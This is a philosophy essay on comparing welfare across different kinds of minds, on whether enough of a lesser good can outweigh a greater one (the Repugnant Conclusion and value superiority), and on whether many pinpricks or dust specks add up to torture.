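The amount of welfare a fixed budget can produce also depends on the size of the minds it is spent on. If welfare grows more slowly than the cost of building a mind, vast numbers of tiny minds would produce the most welfare, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds would. It would be a strange coincidence if minds of exactly human size produced the most welfare for the money.

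Shulman and Bostrom also include how fast digital minds could copy themselves. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that this confuses a single being that benefits more than we do with a population that outnumbers us. The objection is fair, since a billion minds like ours would have a large total claim on resources even if none of them had a wider welfare range than a person.

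A defender of the similarity view could dismiss all this bliss as too unlike ours to matter much, but a hedonist can't. Shulman and Bostrom accept that a simple utilitarian would have to give the super-beneficiaries everything and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful. They suggest a compromise in which the super-beneficiaries get 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans get 0.01 per cent. The utilitarian would give up almost nothing, and humans could still do very well, because digital minds might make the world so rich that this share would be many times what we have today.

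### Choosing when we can't agree on a scale

The usual way to choose under uncertainty is to calculate each option's expected value by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. This method can give strange minds great weight. If there is a 1 per cent chance that some digital mind feels ten thousand times as strongly as we do, its feelings count for at least a hundred times ours on average, even if we think it probably feels nothing. The method also requires a common unit of value, which we may not have when choosing between moral theories.

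We could put the theories on one scale by giving the best available outcome a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0 under each theory. In the case of one person and ten chickens, if chickens matter as much as people, helping the chickens achieves ten-elevenths of the good we could do, and helping the person achieves one-eleventh. If a chicken counts for 0.01 of a person, these fractions swap. The two options therefore tie on average, whichever unit we started with. We should help the chickens if there are more than ten and the person if there are fewer, so the rule in effect values a chicken at a tenth of a person.

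This rule avoids the two-envelopes problem but leads to bad choices in other cases. Tomasik imagines someone who is unsure whether only his own welfare matters or the welfare of every animal on Earth does. He can get much closer to his own best possible life than to the best possible outcome for all animals, so under the rule he should probably act selfishly. The rule also can't be applied to a theory on which things could always be better, because that theory has no best outcome to score as 1.

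Tomasik prefers to think of his uncertainty as a parliament. One faction might value a chicken at two-thirds of a human and another at a tenth, and they would bargain over how to divide the money between the projects they favour. Like political parties, they could do this without a shared unit.

The commenter who argued with Lila about humour proposed something similar for the far future. If we thought several kinds of mind might have extremely valuable experiences but couldn't tell which, we could give each kind a share of the universe's resources and keep another share for humans. Suppose one kind has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 100, another has a 50 per cent chance, and each is otherwise worth nothing. If we give everything to the first, the expected value is 60. If we divide resources equally between the two, it falls to 55, but the chance of ending up with nothing falls from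 40 per cent to 20 per cent, as long as the two chances are independent. Someone who only wants the highest expected value will refuse to split, but most people would probably accept a slightly lower expected value to halve the risk of a worthless future.

The proposal needs some way to count kinds of mind, because musical aliens and mathematical aliens would get two shares if they are two kinds but only one if they are the same kind. The commenter also limited the offer to minds whose experiences are not plausibly bad. This limit matters more than the exact shares, because giving a share to minds whose agony we mistook for bliss would be much worse than wasting it on minds that feel nothing. The more unfamiliar kinds of mind we try, the more likely we are to mistake agony for bliss.

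## Can enough of a lesser good outweigh a greater one?

Even if we could measure every experience on one scale, we would still have to decide how to use the measurements. The obvious method is aggregation, which means adding up the value of many experiences or lives and comparing the totals. If only totals matter, a large enough quantity of a very faint pleasure is better than the best life anyone could have.

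J. M. E. McTaggart, the philosopher in the story about the cat, accepted that enough of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one. He compared two lives, which Nebel (2022) describes in *Totalism without Repugnance*. One lasts a million years and is excellent throughout, with a great deal of knowledge, virtue, love and pleasure. In the other, an oyster-like creature is barely conscious, can't love anyone, and feels very slightly more pleasure than pain. McTaggart thought the oyster-like life would be better if it went on for long enough, though he expected other people to find this repugnant.

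Crisp imagines an angel offering you a choice between two lives. One is the life of the composer Joseph Haydn, who will write wonderful music, be cheerful and popular, and die at seventy-seven. The other is the life of an oyster that feels only a mild pleasure, like floating very drunk in a warm bath. When you ask for Haydn's life, the angel offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

Suppose a year as Haydn is worth 1,000 units and a year as the oyster is worth one. Haydn's whole life is worth 77,000 units, so you should choose the oyster if it would live for more than 77,000 years. If its pleasure were a thousand times fainter, it would only have to live for more than 77 million years. Many people would still choose Haydn, however long the oyster lived.

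In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (2004) considers a similar choice between two lives. The Century of Ecstasy is a hundred years of extremely high quality. The Drab Eternity is an endless life with nothing bad in it and nothing good except muzak and potatoes. Parfit accepts that every day of the Drab Eternity would be worth living, but claims that no number of such days could be as good for him as the Century of Ecstasy.

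### Why more is not always enough

The calculation about Haydn assumes that for any amount of one good, some amount of the other is at least as good. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, call this the Archimedean property of value, and it holds for many ordinary choices. If you would rather spend a week in Stockholm than in Copenhagen, a few extra days in Copenhagen would probably change your mind.

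Someone who chooses Haydn has to explain why the oyster's pleasure is different. Perhaps each extra year is worth less than the one before, so the total never reaches the value of Haydn's life. Nebel doubts this, since the oyster doesn't get bored or remember its earlier pleasures. It could enjoy the last repetition as much as the first, like the man with memory loss who hears his daughter's song every afternoon.

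Nebel prefers to give up the single scale. He gives each life two scores, one for important things, which might include friendship and knowledge, and one for trivial things, such as mild sensory pleasure. We could then compare lives as we order words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The oyster's trivial score rises forever, but its important score stays at zero, so Haydn's life remains better.

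This doesn't require an objective-list theory. As Arrhenius and Rabinowicz point out, a hedonist could treat intense and mild pleasures as different kinds. She could claim that no amount of mild pleasure adds up to as much pleasure as the Century of Ecstasy contains. Or she could accept that the Drab Eternity contains more pleasure but deny that it is better. She would then have to give up the claim that more pleasure is always better.

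### The Repugnant Conclusion

Parfit is better known for raising the same problem about populations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* quotes his original formulation, which begins with at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life. The Repugnant Conclusion is that there must be some much larger imaginable population whose existence would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living.

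Anyone who ranks populations by their total welfare has to accept that enough of a lesser good can outweigh a greater one. Ten billion people with a welfare of 100 each have a total welfare of a trillion. A hundred trillion people with a welfare of only 0.01 each have the same total, so adding one more person like them makes the larger population better. Parfit compares this to the way the greatest mass of milk might be in a vast heap of bottles that each contain one drop.

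The people in Parfit's vast population have only muzak and potatoes. Parfit admits in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016) that this description is too simple. People like us might make a fairly good life even in solitary confinement, by composing poems or thinking about intellectual problems, while others would find such a life worse than nothing. He suggests imagining much simpler beings instead, such as lizards that enjoy basking in the sun.

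We can also make the pleasure unfamiliar. Imagine a small world of ten billion people who fall in love, tell jokes and have a welfare of 100 each. A vast world contains 200 trillion creatures that never suffer. Their only experience is a faint pleasure, unlike anything humans feel, when they sense a shift in their planet's magnetic field. If each creature has a welfare of 0.01, the vast world's total is twice the small world's.

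Many people will prefer the small world, but they may have the wrong reason. If they prefer it because the creatures' pleasure is strange, they should change their minds when we replace that pleasure with the pleasure of a warm bath, but I suspect few would. It seems to matter much more that the pleasure is faint and that the creatures have nothing else.

### The best things in life

Parfit thought that we dislike the vast population partly because "the best things in life" have disappeared from the world. He meant the best kinds of creative activity and aesthetic experience, the best relationships between people, and whatever else does most to make life worth living. In one variation, everyone in the vast population has one of these experiences once in their lifetime, and the rest of each life is muzak and potatoes. Parfit still found it hard to believe that this world would be better than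 one with ten billion excellent lives, but he found the idea less repugnant.

An example from Nebel supports this diagnosis. Hardly anyone objects to saying that enough very short oyster-like lives would be better than a much smaller number of very long ones, since no love or knowledge is lost.

Parfit therefore suggested that losing one of the best things in life makes the world worse, even if the people affected gain a great deal overall. He called this view perfectionism, but it concerns what a world contains, unlike Hurka's perfectionism, which concerns how a being develops its nature. Parfit's perfectionist would reject a change that removed Mozart's music from the world, even if it greatly helped the worst-off people and only slightly harmed the best-off.

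Humour at its best seems to qualify. A great comedy is a creative achievement, and laughing together is part of many close friendships. But a weak pun is much closer to muzak, and nobody would refuse a large benefit to humanity to save one. And a world that lost all its comedy but kept love, music and science would have lost far less than Parfit's vast population has.

Parfit describes the best things by how much they contribute to a life, so they could include goods that no human has experienced. An alien art that did as much for its audience as Mozart's music does for us would count among them. This makes his strict claim about losses harder to accept, because a world might lose Mozart's music and gain the alien art. Perfectionism is more plausible as a claim about losing the best things when nothing as good replaces them.

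The same reasoning could count against humans. Perhaps some alien experience is as far above Mozart as Mozart is above muzak. If no amount of muzak can make up for losing Mozart, perhaps no amount of Mozart could make up for losing that experience, and enough alien lives would be better than any number of human ones. Parfit gave a reason to be cautious here, since he thought Nozick's utility monster was a poor test of moral principles because we can't imagine, even dimly, what its life would be like. We can't imagine the feeling of a magnetic field either, but we do know what it is for a pleasure to be faint, and understanding the case takes little more than that.

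Parfit was also worried by how gradually quality declines from the best things to the rest. Haydn is very good, though not as good as Mozart, other composers are nearly as good as Haydn, and eventually we reach muzak. It seems absurd to claim that great benefits can't make up for losing a bad performance of Ravel's *Bolero* when an even worse performance remains. So the perfectionist has to reject such a trade near the top of the scale, where the losses are also small. Parfit said that perfectionism sometimes seemed crazy to him, though he saw no other way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

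### Strong and weak superiority

We can make Parfit's claim more exact. One good is strongly superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other. W. D. Ross thought virtue was strongly superior to pleasure. A good is weakly superior to another if some amount of it is better than any amount of the other.

Under strong superiority, one person with humour and love is better than any number of creatures that feel only the magnetic field. Under weak superiority, ten billion such people might be better than any number of the creatures, even if one such person is not. Most people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion probably have the weaker claim in mind. James Griffin applied it to a single life, suggesting that fifty years at a very high level of well-being might outrank any number of years at a level barely worth living.

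Arrhenius and Rabinowicz proved that if the first good in a finite sequence is strongly superior to the last, then some good in the sequence is weakly superior to the one right after it.

Imagine a hundred kinds of evening, ordered from the funniest you could possibly have to one that barely makes you smile, with each kind only slightly less funny than the one before. If one evening of the first kind is better than any number of the hundredth, the theorem implies that there are two neighbouring kinds, perhaps the 57th and 58th, such that enough evenings of the 57th are better than any number of the 58th. This is surprising because you might barely be able to tell those two kinds apart.

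The proof is short. Begin with just three kinds of evening, A, B and C, where A is strongly superior to C.

1. Some number of A-evenings is better than any number of C-evenings. Call this number *m*. One is enough here, but the rest of the proof works for any number.
2. If A is weakly superior to B, we have found the neighbours we were looking for.
3. If A is not weakly superior to B, then no number of A-evenings is better than every number of B-evenings. So there is some number, *k*, such that *m* A-evenings are not better than *k* B-evenings.
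4. Since one of these two collections must be at least as good as the other, *k* B-evenings are at least as good as *m* A-evenings.
5. But *m* A-evenings are better than any number of C-evenings, so *k* B-evenings are too. B is therefore weakly superior to C.

With a hundred kinds, we apply these steps to the first, second and hundredth. Either the first is weakly superior to the second, or the second is weakly superior to the hundredth. If the first is not weakly superior to the second, we apply the same steps to the second, third and hundredth, and so on until we find a kind that is weakly superior to the next one. If no earlier kind is, then the 99th is weakly superior to the hundredth.

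The proof needs the following assumptions:

- Completeness: of any two collections, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if ten A-evenings are at least as good as twenty B-evenings, and those twenty are at least as good as fifty C-evenings, the ten A-evenings are at least as good as the fifty C-evenings. The same goes for any other three collections.
- The sequence has a finite number of steps.
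- We can have any finite number of each good and compare the resulting collections as wholes.

The proof doesn't assume that the value of a collection is the sum of the values of its parts. It also works if the first good is only weakly superior to the last, so making this more modest claim doesn't avoid the conclusion.

### How radical is the difference between neighbours?

The theorem guarantees only weak superiority between neighbours, and Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example in which no good is strongly superior to its neighbour. In their example, three goods are worth 5, 3 and 2. Each extra copy adds half as much value as the one before, so as copies of a good are added, their total value approaches a limit.

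| Good | One copy | Two copies | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Second | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The first good is strongly superior to the third, because one copy of the first is worth 5 and no number of copies of the third is worth more than 4. But enough copies of the second are worth more than one copy of the first, and enough copies of the third are worth more than one copy of the second. There is still weak superiority between neighbours, as the theorem requires, because two copies of the first are worth 7.5, which no number of copies of the second can reach.

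So strong superiority doesn't require an infinite difference in value. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz conclude that we can either give up superiority or accept that one good may be weakly superior to another while being only slightly better. They suggest the choice depends on which goods are being compared. If two pleasures differ only slightly in intensity, it is hard to believe that enough of the stronger one is better than any amount of the weaker. If an objective-list theory is true, superiority may be easier to accept.

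Another drawback of the example is that the value of a copy depends on how many other copies there are. Many people think that the value of a life does not depend on the number of other lives in this way. They accept independence, the principle that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse.

Given independence, the more modest kind of superiority implies the stronger kind. Suppose that a million of the creatures on the vast world are at least as good as one person on the small world. We can then replace the ten billion people one at a time, adding a million creatures for each, and no replacement makes things worse. The resulting ten thousand trillion creatures are therefore at least as good as the ten billion people. So if those ten billion people are better than any number of creatures, a single person must be as well.

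Karsten Klint Jensen first proved that weak superiority collapses into strong superiority in this way. He used a strong form of independence, which also requires that if a replacement doesn't make the whole worse, the new part is at least as good as the old one. *Weak Independence Is Sufficient for Making Weak Superiority Collapse into Strong Superiority* (Cato 2026) shows that the proof works without this requirement, as long as we keep completeness and transitivity. It also shows that under these conditions some good in the sequence must be strongly superior to its neighbour. In our example, one evening of some kind would be better than any number of slightly less funny evenings, which is very hard to believe.

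### Why every way out costs something

Ranking populations by average welfare avoids the Repugnant Conclusion. But Parfit points out that it might then be best if only the people of the best-off nation, which he took to be Norway, had children. Everybody else's children would lower the average, even if they would be very happy.

Parfit's Mere Addition Paradox shows why it is hard to do better. Suppose ten billion people have a welfare of 100. Now add ten billion people with a welfare of 60, who have no contact with the first group. Their lives are well worth living and harm nobody, so adding them doesn't seem to make the world worse. Next, suppose all twenty billion people have a welfare of 85 instead. The better-off lose 15 each, the worse-off gain 25 each, and inequality disappears, so this looks like an improvement.

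If both judgements are right, twenty billion people at 85 can't be worse than ten billion at 100. Parfit thought most of us believe this outcome is worse, so we have to give up one of these three beliefs. Repeating similar steps, with better reasons for each one, leads to the Repugnant Conclusion.

Gustaf Arrhenius turned puzzles of this kind into impossibility theorems. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* summarises the result as showing that no theory can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, or something even worse, without violating some other intuition about populations. Those who think some goods are superior to others can reply by ranking welfare in something like dictionary order, an answer Nebel attributes to Thomas and Carlson. This ranking avoids the contradiction but brings back the problem about neighbours.

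Some philosophers think we should accept that the vast world is better. They suggest that we may be bad at imagining how much value 200 trillion lives could contain. Parfit answers that we don't have to imagine such a number to understand the belief that no number would be enough.

Others say that we underestimate lives that are barely worth living, and that the lives of affluent Westerners may be an example. This might make Parfit's conclusion less repugnant, but not the conclusion about our vast world, where each creature has only one faint pleasure. It also makes a parallel conclusion about bad lives more repugnant. If we rank populations by total welfare, a large enough number of people whose lives fall just short of being worth living is worse than billions of people who are tortured all their lives. Nebel points out that if ordinary Western lives are barely worth living, lives that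 fall just short might be only slightly worse than ours.

In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), published in *Utilitas*, 29 researchers agreed that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research in population ethics. Some of them think the conclusion is true and others are unsure, so they did not jointly endorse the vast world. But they would not reject a theory just because it ranks that world higher.

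We could say that an extra life improves the world only if its welfare is above some critical level, such as 10. Each person in the small world then adds 90 to its value, for a total of 900 billion.

On the neutral version of this view, lives between zero and the critical level add nothing, so the vast world is worth nothing and the small world is better. But the world would then be just as good if people whose lives were nearly at the critical level had lives barely worth living instead. Parfit calls this the Callous Conclusion.

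On the negative version, lives below the critical level make the world worse. Each creature on the vast world contributes minus 9.99, so the world is worth about minus 2,000 trillion. Ten billion people in torment, with a welfare of minus 100 each, would contribute only minus 1.1 trillion. So a world whose creatures have only ever felt pleasure would be far worse than a world full of torture. Parfit could not see how this view could be true, and I can't either.

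Neither version fully avoids the original problem. If the creatures each had a welfare of 10.01, a world with just over 90 trillion of them would be better than the small world. John Broome thinks this is acceptable because lives at the critical level would be reasonably good. But lizards might be unable to reach the level of a reasonably good human life. In that case, the negative version implies that a lizard that spent its whole life contentedly in the sun would make the world worse.

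One way to claim that some goods are superior is to let each extra life of the same kind add less value than the one before. If the creatures' total value could never pass 500 billion, the small world would be better however many creatures there were. Parfit objects that we can't say the same about bad lives, because the suffering of one more tortured person matters just as much when there are already a trillion others. Nebel adds that the value of creating someone would depend on how many people exist on distant planets, which seems irrelevant.

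Ranking lives in dictionary order avoids both objections and also favours the small world. But it makes a single person with humour and love better than any number of the creatures, which Nebel considers too extreme. He starts with a milder version, in which a population's higher important score outweighs any difference in trivial goods only if the gap between the important scores exceeds some threshold.

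Suppose each person on the small world has an important score of one and the threshold is a million. Ten billion people are then better than any number of the creatures, while one person is neither better nor worse than the 200 trillion, nor equally good. This is more plausible, but Nebel notices a problem with gains below the threshold. A world with half a million more excellent lives and very slightly less trivial pleasure in total still wouldn't be better. He therefore develops a version with more than one threshold. He has since come to seriously doubt that goods can be incomparable in this way at all.

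Anyone who holds a theory of this kind has to decide which goods are important. If we count humour and love as important because they contribute so much to a life, we should be willing to count an alien good as important for the same reason. Counting humour and love as important because they are human would assume the similarity view without arguing for it. The creatures' pleasure is trivial because it is faint and they have nothing else, but a profound experience of a magnetic field might be important.

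In 2016 Parfit proposed that many comparisons of value are imprecise, even for someone who knows all the facts. For example, five minutes of ecstasy couldn't be precisely 7.6 times better than ten hours of amusement. Likewise, Einstein and Bach were both greater geniuses than many bad scientists and composers, but it makes no sense to call Einstein and Bach precisely equal. Parfit takes this kind of case from Ruth Chang, who has proposed a related idea called parity.

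If two things are only imprecisely equal, we can improve one slightly without making it better than the other. Suppose that being a writer would be neither better nor worse for you than being a doctor. Being a slightly less successful writer could also be neither better nor worse than being a doctor, although it would clearly be worse than being the more successful writer. So "not better than" is not transitive, and many changes can together make things worse even if none of them does so on its own.

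Parfit applies this to an imaginary series of human beings who stop developing at earlier and earlier ages. The best lives of adults are not superior to the best lives of people who stop at twelve, which are not superior to those of people who stop at eleven, and so on. But he thinks enough of the best adult lives would be better than any number of lives with only the pleasures of a baby. In the same way, we could connect our two worlds by a series of worlds, each with more inhabitants and slightly worse lives than the one before. Each would be imprecisely equal to the next, but the small world would still be better than the vast one.

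This proposal avoids the theorem about neighbours by giving up completeness, but Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that a related result needs only transitivity. If no amount of the last good in a sequence is better than a certain amount of the first, then at least one good in the sequence has an amount that no amount of the next good is better than. Parfit accepts this and denies that every slight loss in the quality of lives could be outweighed by a large enough gain in their number.

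Parfit also admits his view can be hard to believe. Suppose the people in one group each have a welfare of 101, and a million times as many people each have 95. If everyone had 99 instead, those in the smaller group would each lose 2 and those in the larger group would each gain 4. Parfit has to say that this would not be better, because the best things in life would be slightly less good. He thinks this claim is implausible in itself but less implausible than the Repugnant Conclusion.

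Parfit's critics disagree about what is wrong with his argument. Fanciullo, in *Imprecise Lexical Superiority and the (Slightly Less) Repugnant Conclusion*, argues that his view has objectionable implications of its own. Broome thinks that Parfit was trying to solve a paradox that rests on a "continuum fallacy". Such an argument can go wrong if each loss in quality has to be smaller than the last. Quality might fall from 100 to 75, then to 62.5, and never get below 50, however many steps we take.

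Imprecision does suggest a good way to think about unfamiliar experiences. If the creatures' pleasure were as rich as human love, we might be unable to say that either world was better, and a few more creatures or jokes wouldn't change that. The strangeness of the pleasure would make the comparison less precise without making the pleasure less valuable. The difficulty is that a long series of choices could take a civilisation from the small world to the vast one, losing humour and love on the way, even though no single change was for the worse.

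## Do enough pinpricks add up to torture?

The commenter who defended humour against Lila was sure that a pinprick is less bad than burning alive, and that one burning is less bad than a thousand. The first ranking compares a mild pain with a terrible one, and the second changes only the number of victims. It is harder to say whether a pinprick for each of enough people would be worse than the torture of one person, because both the severity of the pain and the number of victims differ.

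By the second ranking, a thousand burnings are worse than one, even though nobody feels the total. So we can't conclude that pinpricks in different bodies don't add up just because nobody feels their total, as people sometimes do. Numbers count when the pains are equally bad, and we need to know whether they can also make up for a difference in how bad each pain is.

### One long life or many lives

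Stuart Rachels devised a famous version of the problem that takes place within a single life, and Larry Temkin developed it. Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, sets out the three claims behind Temkin's argument:

1. Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only a little less intense but lasts twice as long.
2. Unpleasant experiences form a continuous range, from torture down to the mild discomfort of a hangnail.
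3. Mild discomfort for the whole of a life, however long, is better than two years of excruciating torture.

In a series of 25 imagined lives, labelled A to Y, life A contains two years of torture, life B four years of slightly milder torture, and each later life a slightly milder pain for twice as long as the one before. By the first claim, A is better than B, B is better than C, and so on down to Y, which contains more than 32 million years of a hangnail. If "better than" is transitive, A is better than Y. But by the third claim, Y is better than A. Philosophers call this a spectrum argument, because it connects two very different cases by many small steps, each of which seems acceptable.

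Other versions spread the pain over many people. Norcross asks whether it could be permissible to kill one innocent person to spare a vast number of people another hour of a fairly minor headache. On 30 October 2007 Yudkowsky asked whether it would be worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people to each get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. The number 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents, three to the power of three and so on, with more than seven trillion threes in it. Readers took up the question again in the forum thread *Seq rerun torture vs dust specks*.

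The one-life and many-lives versions could have different answers. In Temkin's case, the same person escapes the torture and gets the hangnail, whereas Yudkowsky's torture victim gains nothing when other people are spared dust specks. Pains in one life can also build on each other. A million pinpricks in one afternoon would be torture for one person but would leave only sore fingers if spread across a million people. Temkin excludes such effects by stipulating that the hangnail never becomes maddening, as a steady drip of water can.

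Which outcome is worse is also a separate question from what anyone may do about it. Someone could agree that the headaches are worse than the death and still think it wrong to kill a person to prevent the headaches.

### Sixty small steps

To see how the spectrum argument works with many people, suppose that torture has a badness of 1,000,000 units and a pinprick has a badness of 1. Sixty steps lead from the torture to the pinprick. Each step divides the intensity by about 1.26 and doubles the number of sufferers. Each sufferer has one pain, and all the pains last equally long.

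| Steps taken | Badness of each pain | Sufferers | Total badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | about 794,000 | 2 | about 1.6 million |
| 20 | 10,000 | about 1 million | about 10 billion |
| 40 | 100 | about 1.1 trillion | about 110 trillion |
| 60 | 1 | about 10^18 | about 10^18 |

Each step makes the total about 1.59 times as bad, because doubling the number of sufferers outweighs making the pain milder. After sixty steps, a billion billion people each have a pinprick, and the total is about a trillion times as bad as one torture.

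If we are willing to add pains together, we don't need the steps, since a million and one pinpricks already come to more than 1,000,000 units. The steps are for people who doubt that such different pains can be added. At each step, they only have to judge whether it is worse for two people to be in pain than for one to be in slightly more pain. If they think two isn't enough, we can use a larger number. In *Infinite Dust Specks Are Worse Than One Torture*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) multiplies the number of sufferers by 100,000 each time. Sixty steps of that size would end with 10^300 pinpricks, but the argument would be the same.

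Norcross argues in the other direction, from mild harms to severe ones. Enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and so on up to mutilation and death. To block this argument, we would have to find a harm so bad that no number of any lesser harm could outweigh it. Death is the most likely candidate, but Norcross doubts that anyone can honestly believe one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe.

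Carlson (2008), in *Aggregating harms*, replies that Norcross's main argument relies on a false assumption. Step-by-step arguments like Norcross's can commit the continuum fallacy that Broome saw in Parfit's paradox, in which the steps keep shrinking and never reach the end. The sixty steps avoid this fallacy because they are all the same proportional size and they end at a pinprick.

### A total that levels off

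Anyone who keeps transitivity but rejects the conclusion has to deny that every step makes things worse. We can do this with the same levels of pain by giving each level a ceiling, B, equal to the badness we gave it before. The ceiling is 1,000,000 for torture and 1 for pinpricks. The total badness of *n* pains at a level is then B(1 − 0.5^*n*). The first pain adds half the ceiling, the second adds a quarter, the third adds an eighth, and the total never reaches the ceiling.

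| Level | Ceiling | Sufferers | Total badness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture | 1,000,000 | 1 | 500,000 |
| One level down | about 794,000 | 2 | about 596,000 |
| Two levels down | about 631,000 | 5 | about 611,000 |
| Three levels down | about 501,000 | Any number | Less than 501,000 |

Two people one level down outweigh one torture victim, and five people at the next level outweigh those two. But no number of people at the third level can outweigh those five. The sequence stops long before it reaches pinpricks. However many pinpricks there are, their total is less than one unit.

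The stop is not entirely abrupt, because at every level, enough sufferers outweigh a single sufferer one level up. But three sufferers at any level outweigh any number one level down, even though the two pains are very similar. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz's theorem requires something like this somewhere in the sequence.

The more serious problem with a ceiling is that each additional sufferer counts for less when more people are already suffering. The first torture victim adds 500,000 units, but the eleventh adds only about 488. If we add the totals for each level of pain, the first person with a pain a thousandth as intense as torture adds 500. So if ten people were already being tortured, it would be better to spare someone this far milder pain than to save an eleventh person from torture. Parfit and Nebel's objections to letting each extra life count for less apply just as strongly to ceilings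 on pains.

We could put ceilings on the total badness of milder pains and let the badness of torture grow without limit. The eleventh torture would then be as bad as the first, but we would have to choose how severe a pain must be to have no ceiling. One more person's broken leg would also still matter less because strangers had broken theirs.

### Should we just accept the sum?

Accepting that enough pinpricks are worse than torture lets us keep both the steps and transitivity. Defenders of this view have to explain why so many people find it absurd, and they usually blame our poor grasp of large numbers. Bentham's Bulldog mentions that people will pay about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000.

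Norcross makes a similar point about Temkin's lives. Two years of torture is a large part of an ordinary life but a tiny part of one that lasts 32 million years. The same proportion of an eighty-year life is about 2.6 minutes, or ten seconds of torture every five years. When he thinks of it this way, Norcross no longer finds the torture worse than a hangnail that never goes away.

This weakens the intuition about Temkin's lives more than the one about many people. A torture victim's fifty years don't become a smaller part of her life when we add strangers with dust in their eyes. The experiment on birds is also only indirect evidence. And as Parfit said about vast populations, we can believe that no number would be enough without imagining one. More direct evidence is limited. In *Clarifying lexical thresholds*, Vinding (2020) says that many people may find it implausible that enough mild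 discomfort could be worse than a day of intense suffering, and cites a small survey that Tomasik ran on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for short online tasks. A survey like this can show how common a judgement is, but not whether it is right.

Norcross (1998) argues in *Great harms from small benefits grow* that most people are already committed to accepting that small harms can add up to outweigh a great one. Suppose that five million people can each either take a one-in-a-million risk of death or have a moderate headache for a day. It seems better that they take the risk, since people run small risks for smaller benefits than avoiding a day's headache. But if all five million take it, we should expect about five deaths. One death would be better than that, and so better than five million headaches. He also points out that it can be better to raise a speed limit, which makes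 journeys more convenient for many people, even though a few more people will die.

Someone could reply that drivers choose their own risks, while a person we kill to cure headaches does not. This is a good reason not to kill her, but it doesn't show that her death is a worse outcome than the headaches.

In the comments on Bentham's Bulldog's essay, a reader named Elif used risk to argue for the opposite conclusion. Elif asked readers to imagine becoming one of a trillion people, without knowing which one. In one world, everybody gets a dust speck. In the other, one person is tortured and the rest live happily. Elif would choose the specks. Another commenter replied that we already live with worse odds. Even if only one road death in a thousand involves more than a minute of excruciating pain, a person in a rich country has a yearly chance of such a death tens of thousands of times greater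 than one in a trillion. People who drive to a restaurant seem to accept such a risk for the sake of dinner. But they may not have thought about it, and a minute of pain is much shorter than fifty years of torture.

A commenter in *Seq rerun torture vs dust specks* gives an argument for adding pains that doesn't use probability. We can restate it with a million people standing in a row. The first has no pain, the second has one unit, the third has two, and so on up to 999,999. If we add one unit to everybody's pain, they have every amount from 1 to 1,000,000. If we instead give the first person 1,000,000 units and leave the others alone, the amounts are the same but in a different order. So unless it matters who has which pain, a million small additions are exactly as bad as one torture.

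Most of the people in the row were already suffering, but Yudkowsky's specks go to people who are otherwise fine. The argument assumes that one more unit is as bad for someone on the edge of agony as for someone who is comfortable, or at least that we should compare only the final pattern of pain. Someone who thinks a speck matters only when it tips a person into agony can accept the result about the row and still prefer the specks.

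I think defenders of the sum rely on intuition just as much as their opponents do, though they can seem to be claiming that they have arithmetic on their side and their opponents have only a feeling. Yudkowsky reports in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* that Paul Gowder made the same point about utilitarianism and judgements about torture and dust specks. We believe that each of the sixty steps makes things worse because it seems so, and we believe that pinpricks can't outweigh torture for the same reason.

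Bentham's Bulldog gives a reason to trust the principles more. If our judgements about particular cases are right 90 per cent of the time, a true principle that covers a hundred cases will appear to be wrong in about ten of them, so one apparent counterexample is unsurprising. But a false principle will usually have more apparent counterexamples than a true one, so the torture case is still some evidence against adding up small pains.

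### Could "worse than" go round in a circle?

Temkin thinks we should take seriously the possibility that "better than" isn't transitive. We could then say that every step makes things worse, but that the billion billion pinpricks are still better than the torture at the beginning. He doesn't claim this is certainly right, because transitivity seems as obvious to him as the claims that conflict with it.

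Norcross uses a runaway trolley to show how a circle of this kind would affect a decision. The driver can send all three of the trolley's cars down one track. The left track leads to one death, the middle track to a million broken legs and the right track to ten billion mild headaches. If he does nothing, one car goes down each track and all three harms occur, which is clearly the worst result. But suppose that the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs are better than the headaches, and the headaches are better than the death. Then whichever track he chooses, another would have been better.

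A person with preferences like these can also lose money and end up where she started. She would pay a penny to exchange the headaches for the broken legs, another to exchange the broken legs for the death, and a third to get the headaches back. She could refuse one of these trades because of what she has already paid or what she might be offered next. But it is strange for past payments or future offers to affect whether a death is better than a million broken legs.

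Giving up transitivity may not even remove the oddity. Bentham's Bulldog mentions Theron Pummer's argument that some "hypersensitivity" to slight differences in pain would remain. At the first of the sixty-one levels, enough people in pain would be worse than one torture, since two tortures are worse than one. Anyone who rejects the conclusion thinks that no number of people at the last level would be. So on their view there must be two neighbouring levels where enough people at one would be worse than the torture, but no number of people with the slightly milder pain would be.

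We reach this result by comparing each level directly with the original torture, without assuming transitivity. Someone who rejects transitivity because she can't believe that a slight difference in pain matters so much therefore has to believe it anyway. She could say that slight differences matter in one sort of comparison but not the other, although it is hard to see why they would.

### Pain that nobody could bear

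If there has to be a change somewhere, there may be a natural place for it. Vinding describes a view on which suffering is unbearable when it is so intense that the sufferer can't consent to it. On this view, one instance of unbearable suffering is worse than any amount of bearable suffering. This fits what many people think about torture and pinpricks, and it bases the difference on how the victim responds to her pain.

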